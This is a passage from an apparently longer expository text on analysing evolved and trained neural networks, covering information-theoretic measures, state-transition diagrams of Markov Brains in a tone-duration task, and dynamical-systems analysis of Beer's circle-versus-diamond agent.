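The second task was Block Catch, a harder version of the falling-block game. Blocks of three sizes fell while moving left or right. The agent had to catch the smallest blocks and avoid the largest, and whether it should catch a middle-sized block depended on the block's direction. It had four sensors with a gap in the middle, so it couldn't identify every block from its sensor readings at a single moment. The features in the matrix were facts about the world, such as the block's size, its direction and whether the agent should catch it.

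Even in perfect players, the memory neurons lacked full information about many of these features. This was still true in the last quarter of each fall, when the agent had mostly settled on what to do. Bohm and colleagues suggest that the agent's own position may hold part of the information, since moving changes what the sensors receive, or that the network may lose the information it used to choose a movement once it has chosen.

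The simplest of the three brains described fits both explanations. By the last quarter of the fall, it had moved under the blocks it should catch and away from the rest. In the flow diagram for that quarter, no arrow led from any sensor, and one memory neuron set the motors according to a stored direction of movement. The block's size could no longer be recovered from memory. In all three brains, the flow diagram for the last quarter was simpler than the one for the whole fall.

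Bohm and colleagues found that the diagrams for the most complex brain were not enough to infer its algorithm. This brain used all eight memory neurons, and signals took up to five time steps to travel from sensors to motors. In the last quarter, two sets of neurons each predicted the next state of one memory neuron, and the wiring allowed either set to be the cause.

### Complex flow and mutations

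Bohm and colleagues also used the number of arrows as a measure of complexity and compared it with robustness to mutation. They took Block Catch networks with perfect scores, produced 100 mutants of each and divided the mutants' average score by the original score. Networks with more arrows tended to lose more of their score. This held for Markov Brains and for recurrent networks with tanh neurons.

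A Markov Brain with more arrows usually has more gates, and therefore more genes for mutations to hit. The recurrent networks help to rule this out as the explanation for the link, because they all had the same number of mutable sites. The published evidence is a plotted trend without correlation coefficients in the text, so the strength of the link is uncertain.

The result is compatible with Tehrani-Saleh's finding that the larger descendants of a hand-written motion detector were generally less sensitive to gate deletions, because adding a gate does not always add an arrow. The spare comparison gate in the variant of the change detector makes it more robust but adds no arrow, since it reads and writes the same neurons as the gate it duplicates. An XOR delay adds arrows without adding a backup. Extra parts can therefore make a network more robust or more fragile, depending on how they are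 connected.

### Information beyond the sensors

A group of neurons may hold information about the world only because the sensors are showing it at that moment. Marstaller and colleagues wanted to exclude this, and defined representation as

R = I(World; Internal | Sensors),

where "Internal" stands for the joint state of the hidden and output neurons. R is the information that internal states give about the world beyond what the sensors give now. A camera whose memory only copies its current sensor readings has an R of zero.

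In the change detector, R is 0 for the current input, because the sensor already shows it, and 1 bit for the previous input. R is also 1 bit for the feature "input has just changed", although M alone gives no information about that feature. Conditioning on the sensor adds the synergy between S and M, and R counts all of it as information in the internal state.

Marstaller and colleagues measured R in the simpler falling-block game from the first section. They described the world with four bits: whether any sensor was active, which side the block was on, its size and its direction. They acknowledge that this choice reflects their own view of what matters. It leaves out much of what a network could represent.

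Average R rose over evolution in both Markov Brains and tanh networks. R correlated with fitness across the 200 final Markov Brains (rank correlation 0.55) but not across the 200 tanh networks (−0.10, not significant). R is therefore a doubtful predictor of success for networks in general. Marstaller and colleagues speculate that tanh neurons make memories harder to form.

They also measured R for each feature and neuron separately. In one perfect Markov Brain, some neurons carried mainly one feature and others carried several, but representations were generally "smeared" over more than one neuron. Finding the best group for each feature would have required searching over combinations of neurons, which fragmentation analysis later did.

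R can also be calculated for past states of the world. Internal states carried more information about the world one time step back than about the present, and still more about the world two steps back. The value was lower for three steps. The likely reason is that a network needs at least two time steps to determine which way a block is moving.

Another group measure in the same study, "synergistic information", is the information that the network's present state gives about its next state, minus the information that each neuron gives about its own next state. It also rose during evolution. The name is misleading because the measure also counts ordinary transfer. The change detector scores 2 bits, one from the XOR gate and one from the copy gate, even though the copy gate involves no synergy.

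### Short recordings

Short recordings bias transfer entropy estimates more for large groups of neurons, because large groups have many more joint states. Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann (2015), in *Bits from brains for biologically inspired computing*, say that analysts will usually need to test against surrogate data, such as shuffled recordings, to tell a real effect from this bias.

The six-step run of the change detector shows the problem. The detector's inputs are random, so nothing in the circuit can predict the next one. Yet in the five recorded transitions, S and M together predict the next input perfectly, and so do M and D. In each pair, only one joint state occurs twice, and by chance the same input followed it both times. Fragmentation analysis of this run would wrongly identify two neurons as storing the circuit's future input.

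In a longer recording of a deterministic network, requiring perfect prediction gives some protection against sets of neurons that predict the outcome only by chance. Small sets repeat their states often, and a single repeat with a different outcome rules a set out. With a lower threshold, or in a noisy network, a few contradictions no longer exclude a set, so the comparison with shuffled data becomes more important.

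### Transfer from groups in evolved and trained networks

Transfer entropy extends to groups in the same way as mutual information, by replacing the past of one source with the joint past of several. In the change detector, the transfer entropy from S and M together to D is 1 bit.

Hintze and Adami used this to compare evolved recurrent networks with networks trained by backpropagation, the standard method that adjusts all the weights at once to reduce the error. One of eight blocks, which differed in size, position and brightness, appeared for two of four time steps, and the network had to identify it at the end. Each network had 16 tanh neurons in its recurrent layer. Hintze and Adami produced 50 networks by each method, all with perfect scores.

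They then measured the transfer entropy from groups of 1 to 15 neurons to a single target neuron, sampling 100 groups of each size per network. To test how important the connections were, they added random noise to the corresponding weights and recorded the loss of performance.

Transfer entropy increased faster with group size in the evolved networks than in the trained ones, and noise in the weights did less damage to the evolved networks. Transfer per source neuron was highest for groups of three in the evolved networks and for groups of two in the trained ones. The distributions of weights were almost the same, except that the evolved networks had more weights at zero. Hintze and Adami conclude that evolution makes information transfer more robust and more focused on small groups.

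They attribute the robustness to redundancy, and suggest that encryption plays no role in these networks because tanh neurons cannot easily compute XOR. The peak at three doesn't fit this explanation well. It means that an average group of three transfers more than three times as much as an average single neuron, whereas redundancy would make it transfer less than three times as much. Either there is some synergy, or the estimates for larger groups are too high. The second is quite possible, since for groups of three sources the frequencies of 32 combinations have to be estimated from only 24 different trials of four steps per network. The same problem affects both kinds of network, so the difference between them is probably more reliable than the exact position of the peaks.

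Transfer entropy did not correlate with the importance of the connections for any group size, so measuring groups instead of pairs did not help identify which connections mattered. The comparison covers only one task and one version of each method, and the paper names two different training algorithms for the backpropagation networks.

### Effective networks of spiking agents

Another way to study a group is to measure transfer entropy between every pair of its neurons and compare the resulting pattern across trials. Neuroscientists call this pattern an effective network. It can change from one task to the next even though the wiring stays the same.

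Candadai Vasu and Izquierdo (2017), in *Evolution and Analysis of Embodied Spiking Neural Networks Reveals Task-Specific Clusters*, evolved agents that had to catch falling circles and avoid falling lines. Spiking neurons, which send brief pulses as biological neurons do, connected seven sensors to two motors. They tried networks with one to six of these neurons and found that two were enough to solve the task.

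The most detailed analysis was of an agent with three spiking neurons and a fitness of 97.8%. Each of its 48 trials yielded an effective network, and when these networks were grouped by similarity, the circle trials and the line trials formed two separate clusters. In the recordings, one neuron was silent when the agent avoided a line and became active when it had to centre itself under a circle, which may explain the two clusters.

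To compare agents, Candadai Vasu and Izquierdo counted the smallest number of clusters that contained only one type of trial, and defined

CSC = 1 − (number of clusters) / 48.

CSC is highest, at about 0.96 (the paper reports 0.95), when there are two pure clusters. All the agents with this maximum performed well, and fitness rose with CSC for every network size. But some agents with a fitness above 90% had a CSC as low as 0, so separate effective networks are not necessary for good performance.

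Candadai Vasu and Izquierdo say they claim only a correlation, but they also call a high CSC sufficient for success. The clusters may be an effect of successful behaviour rather than its cause. An agent that catches circles and avoids lines moves differently in the two cases and therefore receives different input, which could by itself produce different patterns of activity. They also computed transfer entropy pairwise and averaged it over whole trials, which would miss synergy and any change of pattern within a trial.

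### Information relays and the number of groups

The number of possible groups doubles with every added neuron, just as the number of possible lesions doubles with every added component. Fragmentation analysis saves time by testing the smallest sets first and stopping at the first one that carries the information. With 16 neurons, only 696 of the 65,535 sets have three members or fewer. But if the information is spread over many neurons or absent, the search has to test most or all of the sets.

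Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, look for the hidden neurons that pass information from a network's input to its output. Relay information is the information that the input, the output and a group of hidden neurons all share, given the state of the other hidden neurons. The search starts with all the neurons in the group and, at each step, removes the one whose loss reduces this information least, until a single neuron is left.

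When neurons carry information synergistically, it matters whether the search removes neurons or adds them. To find the neurons that determine the next value of D in the change detector, the analyst starts with S, M and D. Removing D loses no information, while removing S or M loses the full bit, so the search correctly keeps only S and M. A search that started with single neurons and added the best one each time would have no basis for choosing the first, because every neuron scores zero on its own.

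Hintze and Adami tested the method on networks with 20 hidden neurons, trained to recognise handwritten digits. The stepwise search takes about 30 seconds, while testing all groups takes about 24 hours. Fewer than 0.9% of the possible groups held at least as much information as the ones the search found. The search can go wrong when two groups carry the same information, because removing a neuron from either group then loses no information, and the choice of which group to keep is arbitrary.

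As a control, they built a second network from ten small ones, each of which recognised a single digit with two hidden neurons. They therefore knew which neurons carried the information about each digit, and the method identified the right pair for each. In the ordinary network, the information about each digit was spread over many neurons, and the groups for different digits overlapped.

They also knocked out groups of neurons and compared the damage with relay information. In a regression that accounted for group size, relay information explained at least 75% of the variation in damage in the assembled network and at least 45% in the ordinary one. The method has not yet been shown to work on evolved or recurrent networks, where information can circulate for several time steps instead of passing through one layer.

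More recent work on trained networks has looked for functional groups by measuring performance rather than information. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) describes networks that learned several rules at once. The researchers extracted a subnetwork for each rule, and it kept higher relative accuracy on that rule than on the others. Its performance on the other rules varied between families of tasks because some of the underlying computations overlapped. Backpropagation can therefore produce partly specialised groups, even though the digit network showed no clear modules.

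### Information that is present but unused

Finding information in a group of neurons does not show that the network uses it. In the assembled digit network, one hidden neuron appeared to relay information about the digit 1, but removing it did not reduce the information in the full set, because other neurons carried the same information.

The last row of the change detector's matrix is a simple example of unused information. M and D together hold the input from two steps ago, which the circuit does not need. An ordinary knockout would not reveal this. Fixing M lowers accuracy to 50% because the circuit loses the previous input, but the drop could be mistaken for proof that the older input matters.

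A better test is to flip D after reading the answer and before the next update, which changes only the information in question. M still holds the previous input, but M and D together now give the wrong value for the input before that. Because no gate reads D, all later answers remain correct, and the experimenter can conclude that the circuit doesn't use the older input.

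## Mapping the states of a binary network

A map of a network's states shows the procedure that its parts carry out together, whereas knockouts and information measures describe the network through its parts. For a deterministic Markov Brain, the map is a finite-state machine that describes the network exactly.

### States and transitions

The state of a Markov Brain, for this purpose, is the list of values of all its neurons except the sensors. Because the environment sets the sensors, the analyst treats their values as the input instead. If all the gates are deterministic, the present state and the input fix the next state:

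S(t+1) = T(S(t), σ(t)),

where σ(t) is the sensor reading at time t. T is a table with one entry for each combination of state and input. A network of 16 neurons with one sensor has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible states and two possible inputs, so its table has 65,536 entries.

Both Tehrani-Saleh and Hintze and colleagues name a state by reading the neurons' values as a binary number and writing it in decimal. A network whose neurons are all silent is in state 0, which is where every trial starts. The analyst then builds the diagram as follows:

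1. Run the network on a trial and record the state, the input and the next state at every update.
2. Do the same for all other trials and discard repeated entries.
3. Draw one node for each state and one arrow for each recorded transition, labelled with the input.
4. Mark the decision states, which are the states the network is in when the experimenter reads its answer.

In such a state-transition diagram, a repeating input produces a loop of states, the discrete counterpart of an attractor in a continuous network. A branch is a state from which the inputs 0 and 1 lead to different states. If both inputs lead to the same state, the input at that moment makes no difference. When arrows from different states meet in one state, the network loses what distinguished their histories, because its later behaviour depends only on its current state.

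### The change detector as a two-state machine

Without its sensor, the change detector has two neurons, M and D, and therefore four states. Numbering them as 2M + D gives this table:

| State | M | D | Next state if S = 0 | Next state if S = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The six-step run from the first section passes through states 0, 0, 3, 2, 1 and 3. A constant input of 0 holds the circuit in state 0, and a constant input of 1 holds it in state 2. An alternating input drives it back and forth between states 1 and 3, and D fires in both.

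States 0 and 1 have the same next states, and so do states 2 and 3. The members of each pair differ only in D, which no gate reads, so they differ only in the answer the circuit has just given. The analyst can therefore attach the answer to the arrow instead of the state, by labelling each transition with the value that D takes at the end of it. Only two states are then needed:

| State | Input 0 | Input 1 |
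|---|---|---|
| Last input was 0 | Answer 0, stay | Answer 1, switch |
| Last input was 1 | Answer 1, switch | Answer 0, stay |

The algorithm fits in a sentence: remember the last input, and report a change if the new one differs from it.

The variant with a spare comparison gate has the same table, so the diagram cannot show the redundancy that made gate knockouts misleading. Adding a second memory neuron that copies S doubles the number of possible states to eight, but the circuit still visits only four because the two memory neurons always hold the same value.

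### Merging equivalent states

Two states are equivalent if every possible sequence of future inputs produces the same answers from both. With a complete table, an analyst can find all the equivalent states by grouping:

1. Put states in the same group if they give the same answer to each input.
2. Split any group in which the same input sends some members to one group and some to another.
3. Repeat step 2 until no group splits, then replace each group with a single state.

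For the change detector, step 1 already gives the groups {0, 1} and {2, 3}, and neither splits. The order of the splits does not affect the result. Wolfram Science's *Finite automata* explains that the Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees a unique smallest deterministic automaton. Finding it can be extremely hard when starting from a nondeterministic automaton, in which one input sequence can follow several paths. A deterministic Markov Brain avoids this difficulty. Each round of splitting adds at least one group, so there cannot be more rounds than states.

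Finding the smallest state machine takes little time for a network of 16 neurons, whereas finding the smallest equivalent circuit is probably intractable. But the number of states doubles with every added neuron, so this advantage disappears for large networks.

How many states can be merged depends on which outputs count. If the experimenter reads the output only once per trial, states that produce different outputs at other times may also be equivalent for the task.

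### Judging the length of a tone

Tehrani-Saleh, Devin McAuley and Christoph Adami made the most detailed use of state-transition diagrams on evolved networks, in a study that forms a chapter of Tehrani-Saleh's 2021 dissertation and appeared in *Neural Computation* in 2024. The networks received a rhythm in which one tone differed in length from the rest, and had to classify this odd tone as longer or shorter.

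The task copies an experiment on human listeners by McAuley and Fromboluti (2014), in *Attentional entrainment and perceived event duration*. Listeners tended to underestimate the length of an odd tone that came early and overestimate that of one that came late. The aim was to find out whether evolved networks would make the same mistakes, and if so, why.

Each trial consisted of nine tones at regular intervals. The odd tone was the fifth, sixth, seventh or eighth. One sensor received a 1 for each time step of sound and a 0 for each step of silence. One neuron output the answer, and 14 more were available for computation. The period of the rhythm, from the start of one tone to the start of the next, ranged from 10 to 25 steps, and the standard tone lasted about half the period. The odd tone could have any length from 1 step to one less than the period, except the standard length.

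Human listeners could recognise the odd tone by its higher pitch, but the networks could distinguish it only by its length. The experimenters read the networks' answer at the end of the period that contained the odd tone. During evolution, the odd tone always started on the beat.

The researchers evolved 50 populations for 2,000 generations, using only deterministic gates, and kept the best network from each. These networks had an average fitness of 98.0%. They also followed Weber's law, as human perception does. The smallest difference in length they could reliably detect grew in proportion to the length of the standard tone and averaged about 6% of it.

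The networks then received odd tones that started early or late, a timing that had never occurred during their evolution. They made the same kind of errors as the human listeners, and the errors grew as the tone moved further from the beat.

The gate logic was too opaque to explain this, so the researchers examined the networks' states instead. The opening tones drove each network into a loop of states, which it repeated as long as the rhythm continued. The loop was as long as the rhythm's period in 77.6% of trials, and a multiple of that period in others. In 93.6% of trials, the network left the loop exactly when the odd tone began to differ from a standard one.

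A deterministic network with a finite number of states must eventually enter a loop if its input repeats, even if it has evolved no sense of rhythm, so the loop itself is unsurprising. A network that ignored the tones could repeat a single state. Departures from the loop are better evidence of a sense of rhythm, because they show that the network's position in the loop encodes what input should come next.

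### One network, step by step

The dissertation shows the diagram of one network processing a rhythm with a period of 10 steps and a standard tone of 5. *What gets your attention?* (2024), a post on the Adami laboratory's blog, explains the state labels. The network uses 14 of its 16 neurons, and the labels cover 12 of these, leaving out the sensor and the decision neuron.

From state 0, the first two steps of sound take the network through states 1510 and 2919. The third takes it to state 997, which is part of the loop. For the rest of the rhythm, it goes through the same ten states in every period:

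| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State reached | 961 | 2914 | 997 | 2882 | 485 | 1862 | 867 | 839 | 359 | 3911 |

If the odd tone lasts only 4 steps, the first mismatch comes at step 5, when the network is in state 2882 and receives a 0 instead of a 1. The network leaves the loop and ends the period in state 2884, where the decision neuron is silent, which signals "shorter".

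If the odd tone lasts 6 steps, the mismatch comes at step 6, but the network stays in the loop because state 485 leads to state 1862 whether the input is 0 or 1. The network therefore goes through the same states as for a standard tone and ends in state 3911, where its answer is "longer".

The network would therefore also call a standard tone "longer". This error did not reduce fitness during evolution, because the odd tone never had the standard length. The network only had to put the boundary between 4 and 6 steps and did not need to distinguish 5 from 6.

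### Attention, experience and perception

To discuss the errors, the researchers gave three psychological terms a definition in terms of states:

- A network pays no *attention* to an input in a given state if the next state is the same for every value of that input. It pays less attention to a stretch of input the less that stretch affects later states.
- Its *experience* of a sequence of inputs is the sequence of states it passes through.
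- Its *perception* of a sequence is the state it is in when it gives its answer. Two sequences that lead to the same decision state produce the same perception.

When the network in the example is in state 485, it does not attend to the input. It experiences and perceives the 6-step tone exactly as it does the standard tone.

An analyst can check these stipulated definitions against the transition table, but they do not show that the network is aware of anything or that human attention works this way. The definition of perception is also stricter than the task requires, because two decision states that give the same answer count as different perceptions if any neuron differs, even one that has no effect on later behaviour. Merging equivalent states before the comparison would remove such differences.

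### Errors on early and late tones

When the networks misjudged early or late tones, their decision states were almost always ones they had also visited on trials with on-time tones. Across all 50 networks, the decision state was new in only one misjudgement. The researchers had first suspected that early and late tones pushed the networks into unfamiliar states. The networks did enter new states on these trials, 22 on average, compared with about 70 that they had visited on trials with on-time tones.

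They next measured the mutual information between the decision state and the odd tone's start time, end time and duration. The end time was the best predictor. It was about equally informative for all rhythms, while the start time and duration became less informative as the period grew.

The example network shows how this produces an error. Suppose that the odd tone lasts 4 steps but starts 2 steps late. It then ends at the same moment as an on-time tone of 6 steps:

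| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-time tone of 6 steps | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State reached | 961 | 2914 | 997 | 2882 | 485 | 1862 | 867 | 839 | 359 | 3911 |
| Late tone of 4 steps | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State reached | 833 | 2918 | 997 | 2882 | 485 | 1862 | 867 | 839 | 359 | 3911 |

The missing sound changes the network's state at first. In binary, states 833 and 961 differ in one neuron, and so do 2918 and 2914. But 2918 and 2914 both lead to 997 when the sound is on, so the network then has no record of the late start and wrongly answers "longer".

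The opposite error occurs when a 6-step tone starts 2 steps early, so that it ends when an on-time 4-step tone would. *What gets your attention?* reports that the network finishes in the same state for both tones, and it classifies the 6-step tone as "shorter".

A simple rule summarises both cases. If a tone of length d starts s steps late (with s negative for an early tone), it ends s + d steps after the beat. A network that relies only on the end time answers "longer" when

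s + d > L,

where L is the length of the standard tone. For on-time tones, s is 0 and the rule is correct. For other tones, it misjudges the length by exactly s steps, so the error grows with the shift, as it did in the experiment.

To see how often this happened, Tehrani-Saleh and colleagues looked, for each misjudged early or late tone, for a correctly judged on-time tone in the same rhythm that ended at the same moment. They then checked whether the network's decision state was the same for both tones. The states matched for a median of 69.5% of a network's misjudgements. If the network had been equally likely to end in any of its states with the relevant answer, the median would have been about 7% for "shorter" and 2% for "longer".

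This chance level is probably too low. A network can be in only a few of its states at the end of a given period in a given rhythm, so some agreement is likely whatever the network relies on. The result for end times is stronger when combined with the mutual information, which compares the end of the tone directly with its start and length. The result also doesn't explain about three in ten of a typical network's misjudgements.

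The researchers also compared the full sequences of states in the matching cases. They counted back from the shared decision state to the first difference, which in the example gives 8 identical steps out of 10. They also counted all the positions at which the two sequences agreed. The two counts were equal in 91.5% of cases, so the sequences usually differed at every step until they converged. After that they had to stay identical, because the network was deterministic and the remaining inputs were the same. An unexpected start therefore changed the networks' early states, but the networks later returned to a familiar path.

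During evolution, every tone started on the beat, so the start carried no information and the end was enough to determine the length. A network could also solve the task by counting from the start of the sound, comparing the count with the standard length when the sound stops, and holding the answer until the end of the period. It would score just as well on the trials used in evolution, and it would also judge early and late tones correctly. The diagrams show which of the two algorithms a network uses, which can't be determined from its fitness score.

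Tehrani-Saleh also draws conclusions about human hearing. In one established theory, the start and end of a tone switch an internal clock on and off. In another, dynamic attending theory, a rhythm creates peaks of attention at the moments when tones should start. Tehrani-Saleh argues that both are incomplete, and that attention goes to the parts of a signal that are hardest to predict. Such a mechanism can produce human-like errors in the networks, but this does not show that it causes the errors in people, who have spent their lives hearing sounds that start at unpredictable times. The dissertation leaves open whether an experiment on human listeners could distinguish the three accounts.

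### Loops for long rhythms

The diagrams may also explain the errors on long rhythms that occurred even when every tone was on time. For each rhythm, the researchers estimated the tone length at which the networks were equally likely to answer "longer" or "shorter". This length was within half a step of the standard tone's length for periods up to 22. For a period of 25, it was 13.8 steps, compared with 12 for the standard tone.

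If a network passes through the same state twice in one period, its state does not distinguish those two moments. For example, a loop through states 6, 3, 1 and 1 has a length of four but only three distinct states. Tones that end at the first and second visits to state 1 can then lead to the same path and the same answer.

For short rhythms, the most common number of distinct states in a loop equaled the period. For the longest rhythms, it tended to differ from the period, and these rhythms also had large errors. After evolution continued to 10,000 generations, more loops reached the expected size and the errors shrank, but the longest rhythms remained the worst. Training the networks on more examples of long rhythms made little difference.

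Tehrani-Saleh attributes the pattern to evolutionary history. The networks learned the short rhythms first, so their solutions for long rhythms had to build on the existing ones. However, loop size and error are only correlated across rhythms and generations, and the greater difficulty of long rhythms could explain both.

The dissertation treats one distinct state per time step as the optimum, but not every network needs this. A network that counts from the start of each tone could stay in a single state during the silence. For a standard tone of 5 steps, its loop would need only six distinct states, whatever the period. The expected loop size therefore applies to networks that track their position in the rhythm, as the evolved ones seem to do.

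### States that the trials do not reach

On trials with on-time tones, a network visited about 70 of its 32,768 possible states, or about 0.2%. The periods of the 16 rhythms add up to 280 steps, so the loops for different rhythms probably share many states. Having so few visited states makes the diagram manageable, but a diagram built from recordings covers only a tiny part of the transition table.

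Hintze and colleagues show only the transitions that matter to fitness, because evolution has shaped these. This is sensible for explaining how a network does its task, but it is not enough to predict how the network will respond to a new kind of input, which may cause an unused transition between familiar states or lead to a state that no trial has reached.

Missing arrows can also cause states to be merged incorrectly. The six-step run of the change detector contains only five of the eight possible transitions. It includes state 1 with input 1 and state 2 with input 0, but not state 1 with input 0 or state 2 with input 1, so nothing in the recording contradicts merging states 1 and 2. The merged diagram would wrongly show the circuit reporting a change when it receives a 0 in state 1, even though state 1 means that the last input was also 0.

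For a deterministic network with one sensor, the analyst can fill these gaps by computation. Starting from state 0, they look up the next state for each input, then do the same for every new state until no more appear. This takes at most 65,536 look-ups for a network of 16 neurons and finds every state that any sequence of inputs can produce. The analyst can then merge equivalent states safely, although the resulting diagram may be much larger than the one for the task.

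### Random gates and several sensors

With probabilistic gates, the same state and input can lead to several next states, so each entry of the table becomes a set of probabilities. Suppose the change detector's copy gate fails on 10% of the steps when it should store a 1. From state 0 with input 1, the circuit goes to state 3 with probability 0.9 and to state 1 with probability 0.1. State 1 no longer guarantees that the last input was 0, so the simple description of the two states is no longer accurate.

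The analyst can calculate these probabilities from the gate tables or estimate them from repeated runs. But a random network may leave a loop without any mismatch in the input, so counting exits, as in the duration study, would no longer reliably show what the network had detected.

Each additional sensor doubles the number of possible arrows from every state, so a motion detector with two sensors has up to four arrows per state and an agent with four sensors has up to 16. Hintze and colleagues suggest either drawing a separate arrow for each combination of inputs or holding all but one input fixed. Fixing inputs makes the diagram easier to read, but it hides any behaviour that depends on how the inputs change together, which is what the network has to detect in the motion task.

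An agent's movements affect what it senses next. In the falling-block game, a path through the diagram may therefore be impossible even though each arrow on it is correct, because no movement of the agent and the block would produce that sequence of inputs. To exclude such paths, the analyst must add the positions of the agent and the block to the state, which makes the diagram even larger.

Even the diagram for one rhythm and a few odd tones has more than 20 states, and a diagram for all 16 rhythms would be hard to follow by eye. The duration study therefore used diagrams for individual examples and a program for questions about all 50 networks, such as when each network left its loop and which trials ended in the same state.

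## Mapping the states of a continuous network

Neurons in a continuous network can take any value within a range, so the network has infinitely many states, too many to list in a table. Analysts instead study the flow, which is how fast and in what direction the activity changes from each state. A few landmarks, such as resting points and loops, organise the flow and replace the nodes and arrows of a state-transition diagram.

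### One neuron that remembers

The usual model for evolved agents is the continuous-time recurrent neural network (CTRNN). Each neuron i has a state sᵢ, which changes according to

τᵢ dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(sⱼ + θⱼ) + Iᵢ.

Here wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, θⱼ is a bias and Iᵢ is the external input. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a state into an output between 0 and 1. The time constant τᵢ determines how slowly the neuron responds.

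A single neuron that excites itself is enough to show how such a network stores information. With a self-connection of 8 and a bias of −4, the equation becomes

τ ds/dt = −s + 8σ(s − 4) + I.

A fixed point is a state at which the right-hand side is zero, so the activity does not change. With no input, this neuron has fixed points at 0.17, 4 and 7.83. The slope of the right-hand side at a fixed point determines whether the point is stable. At 4 the slope is −1 + 8 × 1/4 = +1, so small deviations grow and the point is unstable. At the other two it is −0.83, so small deviations die out and the points are attractors. The unstable point is the boundary between them, so a neuron that starts below 4 goes to 0.17 and one that starts above 4 goes to 7.83.

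The input changes this picture:

| Input I | Low stable point | Unstable point | High stable point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 4.00 | 7.83 |
| 1 | 1.79 | 2.66 | 8.94 |
| 2 | none | none | 9.98 |

As the input rises, the low point and the unstable point approach each other, and at I ≈ 1.07 they meet and vanish. Such a change in the number or stability of fixed points or loops is called a bifurcation. This bifurcation lets the neuron work as a switch. An input of 2 takes the neuron from the low state past 4 in about three time constants. When the input ends, the neuron continues to 7.83 and stays there, much as a copy gate in a Markov Brain keeps a 1 by writing it back. An input of −2 resets the neuron to the low state.

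An input of 1.1 also leaves only the high state, but the neuron needs about 26 time constants to get past 4. It slows down near 2.24, where the two fixed points disappear at a slightly lower input. A shorter pulse of this strength has no lasting effect.

With several neurons, the slope becomes a matrix, the Jacobian, which gives the effect of each neuron's state on every neuron's rate of change. Its eigenvalues determine how small deviations develop along different directions. A deviation grows if its eigenvalue's real part is positive and shrinks if it is negative. A nonzero imaginary part makes the activity rotate.

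Two neurons can produce a limit cycle, a closed loop of activity that repeats by itself. Suppose each neuron excites itself with weight 6, the first excites the second with weight 6, and the second inhibits the first with weight −6. With biases of 0 and −6, equal time constants and no input, the only fixed point is at s₁ = 0 and s₂ = 6. Its eigenvalues are 0.5 ± 1.5i, in units of one over the time constant, so activity near it spirals outwards. The activity stays bounded because the outputs cannot exceed 1, so it settles into a limit cycle around the fixed point.

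### An agent that catches circles and avoids diamonds

*The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) applied these ideas to a simulated agent. The agent can only move left and right, and one object at a time falls towards it at a constant speed. Seven rays measure the distance to the object, and each feeds a sensory neuron. The sensory neurons connect to five interneurons, which connect to two motor neurons. An evolutionary algorithm set the connection weights, biases and time constants, with the left and right halves of the network kept symmetrical. The fitness score rewarded the agent for ending up directly under circles and far from diamonds.

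Seven of 14 runs with slightly different set-ups produced an agent that scored above 90%. The best agent scored 99.83% on the 24 trials used in evolution and 97.08% on 10,000 trials with random starting positions. It centres itself under the object, then sweeps from side to side. If the object is a circle, the sweeps become smaller until the agent is centred, but if it is a diamond, the agent moves away.

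The agent tells the two shapes apart mainly by width. The circle fits exactly inside the diamond, so they differ only at the diamond's corners. When Beer added either side corner to the circle, the agent avoided the resulting shape, but adding the corner facing the agent made almost no difference.

Beer then analysed the mechanism at three levels, starting with the network, body and environment as one system. This system has 16 variables, 14 for the neurons and two for the position of the object relative to the agent. It has no fixed points or limit cycles, because the object never stops falling, so Beer examined the paths that the trials take. When he plotted the object's position against the output of one interneuron, the paths from the left and from the right formed two bundles that wound around each other. For circles, the bundles crossed three times and then merged at the midline, where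 the agent catches the object. For wider objects, they unwound and missed each other.

This picture explained why the agent mistakenly caught some objects that were almost diamonds. For these, the bundles merged one crossing early, at the third. If early merging caused the error, the bundles should also merge at the second and first crossings for two ranges of diamonds wider than the normal 42.4 units. Beer tested wider diamonds and found both ranges. The agent caught some diamonds between about 48 and 54 units wide and again from about 59.

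### Freezing the object

The bundles show what happens but not what causes it. At the second level, Beer separated the agent from its environment by imagining the object held still at one position. The sensory input is then constant, and the network settles at a fixed point that determines the agent's eventual speed and direction. Repeating this for every position gives a map of the agent's long-term response.

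For circles, the long-term velocity is back towards the object in most of the map along the agent's path. The circles that the agent catches end up in a central region close to the agent, where the long-term velocity is zero. For diamonds, the zones where the velocity is away from the object are larger and reach further up, so the agent turns away before it can settle.

The real object keeps falling, so the network never quite reaches the fixed point for the current position. If a neuron has no connections from other neurons or itself and its input rises at a steady rate r, its state ends up lagging the input by rτ. In the agent, the network's lag carries each sweep past the midline. When Beer shortened the interneurons' time constants, discrimination became much worse, so the lag is part of the mechanism.

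It also explains the agent's mistakes. In four example trials, two with circles and two with diamonds, the agent passed through a central region where the long-term velocity is zero. It stopped in one circle trial and one diamond trial and moved on in the other two, because its neurons were in different states when it entered and it had different lengths of time to respond. The map of fixed points alone would have predicted the same outcome for all four.

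At the third level, Beer traced these effects to particular neurons. Interneuron 9 drives one of the sweeps, and interneuron 12 shuts it off early during the final sweep under a circle. Beer predicted that cutting the connection from 12 to 9 for just that moment would make the agent overshoot and avoid the circle, and it did. Permanently knocking out the connection would have been less informative because it would also have changed the agent's earlier behavior.

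The neural account leaves out interneuron 10, which has little influence on the rest of the network. Removing it lowered diamond avoidance only from 99.38% to 99.18%, but circle catching fell from 95.08% to 88.77%. The account therefore covers the main mechanism but not everything the agent needs for its full score.

### The moment of decision

To find out when the agent decides, Beer replaced a circle with a diamond, or the reverse, at different times during the fall. If the agent still responded to the original object, it was already committed at the time of the switch. Commitment came and went during the fall rather than setting in permanently at a single moment. The agent was uncommitted while it first centred itself under a circle, largely committed during the first sweep, and uncommitted again during later sweeps except when it reversed direction. It was firmly committed only around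 the last reversal, when it had almost finished catching the circle.

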